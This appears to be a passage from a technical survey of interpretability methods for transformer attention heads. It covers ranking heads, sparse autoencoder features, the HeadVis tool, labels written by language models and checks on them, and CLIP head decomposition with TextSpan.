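A head scores 1 if all its outputs lie along one direction, and $k$ if they spread evenly over $k$ directions. If they spread over three directions with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it scores 2.8. Xu calls this score the participation ratio, although the name usually refers to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which would give 2.7.

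Xu then adds up the score over the checkpoints $t$ saved during training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(PR_t - 1,\, 0)\; \Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

Because the steps are logarithmic, going from 1 to 10 billion training tokens counts as much as going from 10 to 100 billion. Xu intends the cut-off at zero to stop noisy early values from dominating the total, but the exponential of an entropy is never below 1, so the cut-off has no effect. Heads in Pythia's first layer start training with scores near 60, and these count in full. Xu reports that such heads still rank lower by the total than by the main alternative, the gap between a head's highest and lowest score, because their scores later collapse.

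There is otherwise little evidence for preferring the total. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, ranking by the total put at most one more recognisable head in the top 30 than the alternative did. The average selectivity of its top five heads was 5,791, compared with 155 for the alternative, but one previous-token head with a selectivity of 27,776 accounts for almost all of that gap.

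In the same model, 28 of the top 30 heads fitted a known attention pattern. Fourteen attended to the current token, nine attended to the previous token, and five were induction heads. This mix makes sense because any head that passes on the identity of one token produces varied output when that token differs between texts.

The success rate means less in Pythia 410M, where 65 of the top 80 heads (81%) fitted a pattern. At least 70% of that model's heads pass the threshold as first-token heads alone, so a random list would do nearly as well. The ranking does select a different mix of heads, since only 20 of those 80 are first-token heads. However, the top 30 include only 3 of the 11 heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50, and omit the strongest. In the three models with about a billion active parameters, generic heads from the first two layers dominate the top of the list. Xu therefore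 uses the ranking as a general indicator and relies on attention patterns to find a particular type.

The method can also miss heads that matter to the task used for scoring. Xu trained a small model six times, from different random starting points, to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. In one run, the four heads whose scores changed most were all in the first layer. In another, the top four were in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the first run's four heads from this second model instead lowered accuracy to 25%, although none of them ranked in its top four.

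### Ranking heads by departure from their average behaviour

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compare each head's output with a prediction from the head's own averages. They collect two kinds of average from about 2 million tokens of web text. $W_{st}$ is the attention that the head gives from token $s$ to token $t$ when $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$ is the vector that the head reads from $t$. For a text $X$ in which each token occurs once and the current token is $s$, the predicted output and the deviation from it are

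$$\hat z = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\, \mu_t, \qquad D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat z)$$

where $z$ is the head's actual output. A longer version of the formula handles repeated tokens.

Suppose a head at "sat" gives, on average, 0.3 of its attention to "cat", 0.1 to "the" and 0.1 to "sat". For the text "the cat sat", the prediction rescales these weights to sum to 1, giving 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 each for "the" and "sat". The prediction would be the same for "cat the sat" because it ignores word order.

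To rank heads, Adler and colleagues average the actual and predicted outputs over all texts with the same current token before comparing them:

$$\bar S = \operatorname*{mean}_s \left[\,1 - \cos_c\!\left(\bar z_s,\, \bar{\hat z}_s\right)\right]$$

The subscript $c$ means they first subtract the average over all current tokens, so a vector the head adds everywhere does not hide the differences. They track the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two-thirds of the text, and pool most of the rest.

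The top 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads fall into these groups:

| Group | Ranks | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that pass on a token's position | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 90–99% of the output's variation for a given current token is in directions that encode position |
| Induction heads | 9, 15, 17 | scores of 0.90 to 0.93 on repeated random tokens |
| Name-copying heads and their backups | 11, 12, 13, 18, 20 | Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary and John task |
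| "Content movers" | 6, 8, 14, 16 | texts with the largest deviations, with some decoding of the output |
| No confident label | 4, 10, 19 | – |

The list contains 5 of the 11 name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues identified, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The "content mover" labels are more tentative. For the head ranked eighth, the eight largest deviations all decoded to the topic of the document, but eight extreme examples are weak evidence of its usual behaviour. Adler and colleagues do not claim that these descriptions are complete.

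Previous-token and duplicate-token heads are near the bottom of this ranking. In any one text, the prediction for a previous-token head is poor because the prediction spreads attention over all the words present. Over many texts the errors cancel, since the head's average output depends only on which words tend to precede the current one. Duplicate-token heads are easy to predict because they attend to copies of the current token. Xu's ranking puts many previous-token heads near the top, so neither ranking is a neutral measure of how specialised a head is.

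The deviation also gives a clue to what an unlabelled head does. If $A_t$ is the head's actual attention to token $t$, $\hat A_t$ the predicted attention and $v_t$ the vector the head actually reads there, then

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\, v_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat A_t\,(v_t - \mu_t)$$

The first sum is due to unusual attention, and the second to unusual content at the attended tokens. Unusual attention accounts for more of the deviation in the three induction heads, and unusual content for more of it in the name-copying heads.

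A high deviation does not have to come from learning in context. The average across GPT-2's heads was 0.46 on prompts with planted induction, but it was 0.29 on both ordinary text and random tokens with nothing to copy. During Pythia 160M's training, the correlation across heads between $\bar S$ and the induction score started near zero, peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed, and then fell as other context-dependent heads developed.

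Adler and colleagues repeated the survey on Gemma-2-2B and found some of the same kinds of heads, but no comparable catalogue exists to check the results. In a separate test on this model, they selected the ten heads that deviated most on few-shot prompts and added the heads' combined output to a prompt without examples, to see whether the model would perform the task. This worked for putting verbs into the past tense (96% correct at best, against 87% for heads chosen by their causal effect) but failed for capitals (1% against 91%). A large deviation on a task therefore does not reliably identify the heads responsible for it.

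### Reading every head of GPT-2 small

After the heads are ranked, someone still has to work out what each one does. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) made this easier by first splitting the heads' outputs into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, each with its own fixed direction. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as "the text is about pets".

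They trained an autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small, using the outputs of all 12 heads joined end to end. Each head contributes 64 numbers, so a feature's direction $d_i$ has 768 numbers and divides into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that comes from head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

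If one slice has length 0.9 and the other eleven lengths add up to 0.6, the share of that slice's head is 0.6. Some features have no main head. Neuronpedia lists one from layer 2 whose shares all lie between 0.06 and 0.09, close to the 0.083 of an equal split. A head-by-head survey tends to miss such features.

For each of the 144 heads, one member of the team took the ten features with the highest shares and read texts that activated them. Heads in the first four layers mostly had features for single tokens and short phrases. Heads in the middle layers had more abstract features, such as one for phrases that give reasons, and those in the last layer had mostly grammatical features. The survey found known types, including induction, successor and duplicate-token heads, and some new ones, such as a head that copies prepositions.

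The team examined 30 random features from each layer and could interpret only 80% of them on average, with a range of 60% to 97%.

For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, which made these heads candidates for having a single function. The paper bases its estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic on the other 130. The abstract gives this as "at least 90%", but the count could be too high as well as too low. Some of the 130 may have a single function that the reader did not recognise because the ten features seemed unrelated. The count would be too low if any of the 14 have other functions further down their lists.

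Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case without the autoencoder. The features of L10H2 suggested that it both copies digits ("Image 2/8", then "Image 5/8") and predicts the random characters in shortened web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The survey also helped explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. The top features of L5H1 responded mostly when at least two consecutive tokens matched earlier text. For example, if A B C had appeared earlier, the head predicted C after a second A B. On random tokens, L5H1's induction score rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to over 0.7 with longer matches, while L5H5 scored about 0.7 with just one matching token. The team then changed a token in real text with longer matches so that only one token still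 matched. L5H1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43.

A detector that repeats a long random sequence would give both heads the same label. The difference between them may also explain why L5H1 is not among Adler and colleagues' top 20 heads on ordinary text, even though its deviation rose more than any other head's when they repeated a 128-token passage. Long exact repeats are presumably rarer in ordinary text.

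Features can also suggest what known heads pass on. In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues had found that induction heads send later heads a signal about the position of the repeated name, but could not say what the signal was. Three features in layer 5 suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names in different positions but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against removing those outputs. When they differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%.

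### HeadVis: from a scatter plot to a hypothesis

The autoencoder features describe what heads write, but do not explain why they attend where they do. HeadVis, the browsing tool by Luger and colleagues, covers both. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 in roughly this order:

1. Choose a head from a scatter plot of all the heads, with axes such as layer and induction score. Heads at the extremes are often the easiest to interpret.
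2. Read passages from a broad collection of text, sorted by how strongly the head attends to any one token, and look for patterns.
3. Plot the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it writes most strongly. The plot uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours.
4. Break down individual cases of attention into contributions from interpretable features.

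For the last step, suppose that the residual stream at the current token is approximately $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and at the attended token $\sum_n b_n f_n$, where the $f$ are feature directions and $a$ and $b$ say how active each feature is. Leaving out scaling, the attention score is then

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \; f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n$$

The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend. A similar sum for the OV circuit links the features at the attended token to those the head writes. Luger and colleagues used this method to trace the rhyming head's attention to matching sounds.

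### One head with three behaviours

An earlier study had found an early-layer head that helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In HeadVis, the same head also attended between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" back to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" back to "1". These three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at, and formed separate clusters in all three plots.

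They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, although two of its behaviours both link the parts of a split word or number. A stronger test would be to build three heads, each with one behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for the line-width head.

Even a clear label can have exceptions. When Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The feature breakdown had suggested that the head handled all of these years, and the model splits them all into tokens in the same way.

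A head can write in many directions and use different ones for different functions, so later layers can distinguish those functions without relying on other heads. A neuron with several meanings does need other neurons for this, because it writes along a single direction. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, none of which would make sense alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

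### One head with perhaps a single broad behaviour

Another head was known for picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and its plots showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

The feature breakdowns suggested that the head worked the same way in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue. It attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it when the model was about to produce matching content. The features differed in each case, but the head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, even though they were nearly unrelated in the residual stream. The same test on the line-width head's year features found only other features about years nearby.

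Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one behaviour, but they examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

If they are right, the estimate that 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic may be too high. A person reading the answer-selection head's features one at a time could easily think it does several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues also point out that autoencoders tend to split a broad function, such as copying, into many features because each feature writes in only one direction. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate induction features, each for a different next token. Those features are easy to recognise as one function, but a function with a looser template would be harder to recognise.

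### A head that remains partly unexplained

In a third head, the tokens with the most attention were mainly places, with some people and teams. In test sentences, the head unexpectedly attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one did not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

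The head attends less to cities that match the country, a behaviour called same-set suppression, and its weights help explain why. After averages are subtracted, a country and its own cities have a cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream. Once the head turns them into queries and keys, the similarity becomes −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is close to zero.

The head's pattern is much less clear in ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others involve only places from the same region. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Looking at the tokens alone would not have revealed this. Luger and colleagues found the earlier head by ranking all heads by their attention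 between the two tokens. The public version of HeadVis omits this ranking and the option to enter new sentences.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. But with the other 51 African countries, the median was only 0.27, so most of the original attention depends on something particular to Ivory Coast that the proposed mechanism does not explain.

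## Having a language model write the labels

Several groups have used a language model to interpret and describe attention heads. They automatically collect evidence about a head, show it to the model and ask for a description. The model can answer in its own words, so nobody has to list the possible types first. However, language models can also describe patterns that are not there.

### The MAPS labelling pipeline

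Besides scoring heads for relations chosen in advance, Elhelo and Geva used MAPS to label heads with no particular relation in mind. The labels come from the same table of tokens as the relation scores. A table with 50,000 rows is too long to show to a model, so the pipeline first selects the rows where the head has the most effect:

1. For every token $t$ with embedding $e_t$, compute how much the OV circuit amplifies it, and keep the 30 tokens with the highest values:

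$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{VO}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

2. For each of these 30 tokens, list the five tokens that the head promotes most.
3. Give the 30 lists to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and ask for one sentence about the input tokens and one about the pattern that links them to the outputs, or the word "Unclear" if there is no pattern.

The division in step 1 corrects for differences in embedding length. Doubling the length of an embedding doubles every score in its row, even though the head treats the token the same way. An earlier method took the highest scores in the whole table, so it favoured tokens with long embeddings and could draw most of its examples from a few rows. In GPT-2 xl, the two methods select almost entirely different examples, with an average Jaccard index of 0.01.

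These are four of the lists for head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B:

| Input token | Tokens the head promotes most |
|---|---|
| years | decade, decades, aging, century, life |
| months | year, Year, Year, Year, yearly |
| weeks | months, month, summer, season, year |
| overnight | month, week, weeks, acci, months |

The repeats are probably separate tokens that differ in a detail such as a leading space. GPT-4o described the head as connecting periods of time to related, often longer ones, such as weeks to months. This description fits nearly everything in the table except "acci".

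Other labels are more specific than the lists support. Head 3 in layer 15 of the same model maps "FDR" to 1943 and 1942, and GPT-4o described it as linking historical figures and terms to years that reflect their significance. But the head also maps "lantern" to 1870 and 1880, and "taire", presumably the end of "Voltaire", to 1840 and 1850, long after Voltaire's death in 1778. A looser label, such as "links words with a historical flavour to years", would be safer.

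### Labels for 2,224 heads

Elhelo and Geva ran the pipeline on all 1,200 heads of GPT-2 xl and all 1,024 heads of Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The low shares in early layers are expected because token tables are least reliable there.

Of 107 labelled heads the researchers examined, 38% had semantic patterns, like the head for periods of time. Another 36% had algorithmic patterns, such as capitalising a word, and 26% had linguistic ones, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition".

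These labels describe only what a head writes, and only for the tokens it amplifies most, so they leave out the tokens it suppresses. In later layers, the amplification values are less skewed than in some early layers, so the top 30 tokens stand out less and may be less typical of what the head does.

### What 80% agreement means

Five graduate students checked the labels of 272 heads, 138 from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 xl. For each head, they read the 30 lists and GPT-4o's answer, and counted a pattern as present if it was apparent in at least 20 lists. They agreed with GPT-4o on 80% of the heads about whether there was a pattern.

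The errors were lopsided. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. When they did see one, GPT-4o had described a pattern 95% of the time. From these percentages one can work out roughly how many heads fell into each group:

| | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o found no pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students saw a pattern | 134 | 7 | 141 |
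| Students saw no pattern | 47 | 84 | 131 |
| Total | 181 | 91 | 272 |

The published percentages are rounded, so the row totals could be off by about 15. Roughly half the heads had a visible pattern, so a labeller that always described one would have reached about 52% agreement. GPT-4o described a pattern for over a third of the heads that had none (47 of 131), and those 47 made up about a quarter of the 181 heads it labelled. If the same share of labels were wrong in the full run, about 46% of the 2,224 heads would have a label for a pattern that people can also see, rather than 62%.

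GPT-4o did much better at describing the patterns that existed. The students rated fewer than 2% of those descriptions as poor, although inaccurate ones were more common in lower layers. But they could see GPT-4o's answer, and a confident description may have led them to see patterns they would otherwise have missed. They also compared the labels only with the token lists, not with what the heads do on real text.

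### Labels from singular vectors

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output, with a strength given by its singular value. According to Elhelo and Geva, Millidge and Black (2022) translated these directions into tokens for both heads and MLPs and had a language model interpret them. Elhelo and Geva object that this does not show which inputs lead to which outputs.

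Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, label the directions from text instead, and they include the QK circuit. Before scaling and the softmax, the attention score between the current token and an earlier one splits into

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_m \lambda_m \,(q_m^{\top} x_i)(k_m^{\top} x_j)$$

where $\lambda_m$ is the singular value of part $m$. A part adds a lot to the score when the current token's vector lines up with $q_m$ and the earlier token's vector with $k_m$. The OV circuit has similar directions $v_m$, which determine how strongly the head writes when it attends to a token. Labels for $q$, $k$ and $v$ therefore say which tokens attend, which tokens they attend to, and what kind of content the head passes on.

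Cho and colleagues took the three strongest parts of each circuit for all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they treated each direction and its opposite as separate features. Including the output directions, there were 12,288 features. They ran 5 million tokens of text through the model and had a language model write a label for each feature from the 16 examples that activated it most.

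Head 25 in layer 11 has a $q_2$ for words about celebrating festivals, a $k_2$ for months, holidays and seasonal events, and $v$ directions for Christmas and Halloween. In one text, "pumpkin" attended to "Halloween", and setting $\lambda_2$ to zero weakened this attention, as expected from the labels. The same head's $q_1$ responds to phrases of the form "from [place]", so the method can give one head several labels, whereas MAPS prompts for a single description.

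A model tested each label by using it to pick out, from a set of 28 texts, the 8 that activated the feature. The labels for the festival directions had F1 scores between 0.93 and 1. Cho and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 0.143, but this seems too low. Tossing a coin for each text would score about 0.36, and choosing all 28 would score 0.44.

High F1 scores are weak evidence that singular vectors are meaningful. Cho and colleagues do not treat them as proof, because in earlier work the same kind of pipeline produced plausible labels for random features. Many of their features scored zero, perhaps because they represent something too abstract to recognise from the words in a text.

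### Labels from the neurons a head feeds

Another approach starts from a neuron in an MLP. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a literature survey, describe how Neo and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 and two Pythia models:

1. Find a neuron that predicts a particular token.
2. Find prompts that activate the neuron strongly.
3. Work out which heads are responsible for activating it on those prompts.
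4. Have GPT-4 write an explanation of what those heads do.

The evidence comes from cases where another part of the model responds to the head's output. Token lists and attention patterns don't show this response. But each label covers only the head's effect on one neuron, so a head that feeds many neurons would need many labels, and a head that affects the prediction directly might get none.

### Programs written from attention examples

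A language model can also base its labels on where a head attends. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) splits a head's attention into separate signals, each linking one kind of current token to one kind of attended token. A language model then labels each signal from its 40 strongest examples.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model describe each head with computer code instead of a sentence. They ran simple children's stories through four models and summarised each head's attention as a list of token pairs with their weights. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a Python program to predict the head's attention from the text alone, and revised it once based on the program's best and worst predictions. The programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150, or 9 cents per head.

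A program makes exact predictions, so testing it doesn't require a second language model to interpret the label. Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted attention $\hat A$ and the real attention $A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, and a perfect prediction scores 1. They then checked whether a program written for another head of the same model would fit better:

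| Model | Average IoU of the head's own program | Average IoU of the best program | Heads for which another program fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.46 | 0.61 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.28 | 0.67 | 99.9% |

These figures come from the appendix; the main text gives 0.69 and 0.74 for the best programs. A head's own program can work well and still score below another, because with 143 other programs to choose from in GPT-2 and 703 in TinyLlama, one of them will often do slightly better, especially if many are near-copies. But the gap in TinyLlama is too wide for that explanation. Programs written from a head's own examples averaged 0.28 there, so they usually predicted its attention poorly.

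The best programs are also less informative than their scores suggest. Suppose a head always puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the most recent verb. A program that attends only to the first token scores 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 but misses the attention to verbs, which is what makes the head interesting. This matters because first-token programs fit a large share of GPT-2's heads, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs are not very complex.

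### Agents that run their own experiments

All the pipelines above give the labelling model evidence that researchers have chosen. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.1 choose its own evidence. In each round, the agent reads its latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It can look at a head's attention, translate the studied model's internal vectors into tokens, or replace the head's output with its output from another prompt. Each analysis took 14 tool calls on average.

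The agent described 139 heads and four MLPs from six published studies of how models perform a particular task. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. The agent did well by this measure, but no better overall than Opus 4.1 when given a fixed set of results in a single prompt.

Haklay and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison. Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised the findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The published labels can also be doubtful. Earlier work had called head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but on 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

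*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides a benchmark for language model agents that explain circuits. The agent must assign one of five roles to each component of 84 small circuits and write a note on what the component does. The benchmark has 120 MLP components and 43 attention components, so an agent's overall score would depend mostly on how well it explains MLPs.

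Both projects start from components already known to belong to a circuit, so neither surveys a whole model. At 14 calls per head, labelling every head in Llama 3.1 70B would take over 70,000 calls. Given the result for the single prompt, it would make sense to label every head with a single prompt first and use the agent only for heads whose labels fail a test.

### How to test a written label

A label can be tested only if it is precise enough for an example to contradict it. A vague label such as "connects related concepts" is hardly better than no label, since it would fit almost any list of tokens. Luger and colleagues had no label this precise for the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5. With one, they or a grader model could have checked every example in their dataset and found the ones that did not fit.

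A common way to test a neuron's label is to give a second language model the label and a new text, and have it predict how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher in the first large study of this kind, on GPT-2 XL. They also note that a high score could reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label. They list Neo and colleagues' study among those that used this kind of test.

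MAPS labels could be tested in a similar way, using the tokens ranked 31st to 60th by amplification, which GPT-4o never saw. For each token, a grader given the label would see the head's real outputs and another head's outputs, and pick which are real. If the label is good, the grader should be right much more than half the time.

**Comparison with shuffled labels.** The grader might succeed without using the label, for example because one head's outputs look more orderly. Repeating the test with labels from other heads would reveal this. If the grader picks the right outputs 90% of the time with the label about periods of time and 85% of the time with shuffled labels, the label adds very little. The replacement labels should come from heads in the same layer, since labels from very different heads make the comparison too easy.

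Hayes and colleagues ran a version of this control. They sorted their programs into six categories and replaced heads with random programs from the wrong category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, far more than it did with the best-fitting programs. This shows that the broad category matters, but many of the heads they replaced first seem to be attention sinks, which almost any wrong program would disrupt. Their categories also overlapped too much to pass their own check. Swapping programs within a category would test whether the details of each program are right.

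Replacing a head's attention with a program's output while the model runs is a causal test of whether the description is good enough for the model to use. Replacing a quarter of the heads with their best-fitting programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, this did less harm than setting the same heads to zero. In TinyLlama, the two interventions had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed, so up to that point the test provides little evidence about whether the programs are right.

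The question-answering results need the same caution, because a causal test is informative only for heads that the model needs. The models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of heads replaced, but deleting heads worked nearly as well until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama.

The three pipelines that label every head of a model differ widely in how they tested the results:

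| Source | Prediction test | Control with wrong labels | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhelo and Geva | None, people compared labels with the token lists | None | None for the written labels |
| Cho and colleagues | 28 texts per feature | None | A few example texts |
| Hayes and colleagues | Attention on unseen stories | Programs from other heads and from the wrong category | Programs replace heads in the running model |

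Elhelo and Geva ablated heads selected by their relation scores, not heads that GPT-4o had labelled. A causal test of the written labels would need a prompt for each label, such as a sentence in which "months" should follow "weeks", and a comparison with ablating other heads from the same layer.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a grader nor human labels. Two components with the same function should be interchangeable, so descriptions that group them together should predict which swaps work. Failed swaps would be harder to interpret, because two heads might, for instance, both copy names but write them in directions that different later heads read.

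## Labelling the heads of CLIP with text

CLIP is an OpenAI model that represents images and captions as vectors in one shared space, so a photo of a dog is close to the caption "a photo of a dog". Researchers can therefore compare a head's output with the vectors of thousands of captions and use the best matches as its label, without asking a language model what the head does. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced this method, and later surveys of CLIP's heads mostly build on it.

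### The image vector as a sum

CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training.

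Gandelsman and colleagues studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). The encoder cuts the picture into patches and gives each patch a vector. It also has a class token, an extra position that gathers information from the patches. After the last layer $L$, a matrix $P$ maps the class token's vector $z_0^L$ into the shared space. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the image vector is

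$$M(I) = P z_0^L = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^l$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP of layer $l$ add at the class token. The attention term splits further, because each head adds a weighted sum over the positions it attends to:

$$P a^l = \sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

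Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives from the class token to position $i$. Most of the results come from ViT-L, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and splits each image into 256 patches. Its attention term is therefore a sum of 98,688 vectors (24 × 16 × 257, counting the class token). Adding up the vectors from one head gives that head's contribution to the image vector, and adding up those from one patch gives the patch's contribution. The dot product of a contribution with a caption's vector measures how far that contribution moves the image towards the caption.

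Before applying $P$, CLIP rescales the class token's vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so this step is not a simple sum. Gandelsman and colleagues record this amount for each image while the model runs, treat it as fixed for that image and fold it into $P$.

### Why the survey covers only four layers

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which contributions matter by replacing them with their averages over the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ViT-L's zero-shot accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Accuracy also changed little when they replaced the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four, but it fell drastically when they replaced those four as well. They therefore labelled only the 64 heads in the last four layers.

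The other 320 heads still affect the output indirectly, because the late heads depend on what early layers pass on to them. The test leaves these indirect effects intact. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they left them out, and they later studied the indirect effects of individual neurons in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

### The TextSpan algorithm

TextSpan looks for a short list of captions that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output. If $c_k$ is the head's contribution for image $k$ and $\bar c$ is its average over $K$ images, the variance explained by a set of captions $T$ is

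$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \operatorname{Proj}_T (c_k - \bar c) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\operatorname{Proj}_T$ keeps only the part of a vector that a combination of the captions' vectors can reproduce. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so TextSpan picks one caption at a time:

1. Run the images through CLIP and collect the head's contribution for each.
2. Encode a large pool of captions, and keep only the part of each caption's vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
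3. For each caption, compute its dot product with every output. Choose the caption $r$ whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Remove the chosen direction from every output by replacing $c$ with $c - \frac{\langle c, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$, and do the same to every caption.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's output has two dimensions, one for redness and one for roundness. A tomato gives (2, 1), a red brick (2, −1), a green ball (−2, 1) and a green book (−2, −1). The pool has three captions: "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "a tomato" at (0.8, 0.6).

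The dot products with "red" are 2, 2, −2 and −2, which have a variance of 4. The variance is 1 for "round" and 2.92 for "a tomato", so TextSpan chooses "red". It then removes that direction from the outputs, leaving (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and from the other captions, which leaves "round" unchanged but shrinks "a tomato" to (0, 0.6). The dot products with "round" and "a tomato" now have variances of 1 and 0.36, so TextSpan chooses "round", and the two chosen captions together explain all the variance.

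To build the real pool of captions, Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write general image descriptions, then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This gave 3,498 sentences. ViT-L still reached 72.77% accuracy when they replaced each late head's output with its projection onto 60 captions and replaced everything else with averages.

That result is less impressive than it looks. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) reports that each head's OV matrix in this model has a rank of 64, so 60 different directions span nearly everything the head can write, whatever the captions are about. Shorter lists are a better test, and the ChatGPT captions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every length tested, from 10 to 60.

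### The roles found

Many of the lists centre on one property. These are some of them, along with one that does not:

| Head | Property | Content of the top captions |
|---|---|---|
| L22H1 | Shape | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| L22H10 | Colour | yellow, orange, cold green tones |
| L23H10 | Counting | six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
| L21H11 | Geographical location | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro |
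| L22H7 | Season (not named in the paper) | winter wonderland, spring blooms, autumn leaves |
| L20H5 | None apparent | Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K |

Several heads can share a property. At least four of the 64 have lists made up mostly of colours.

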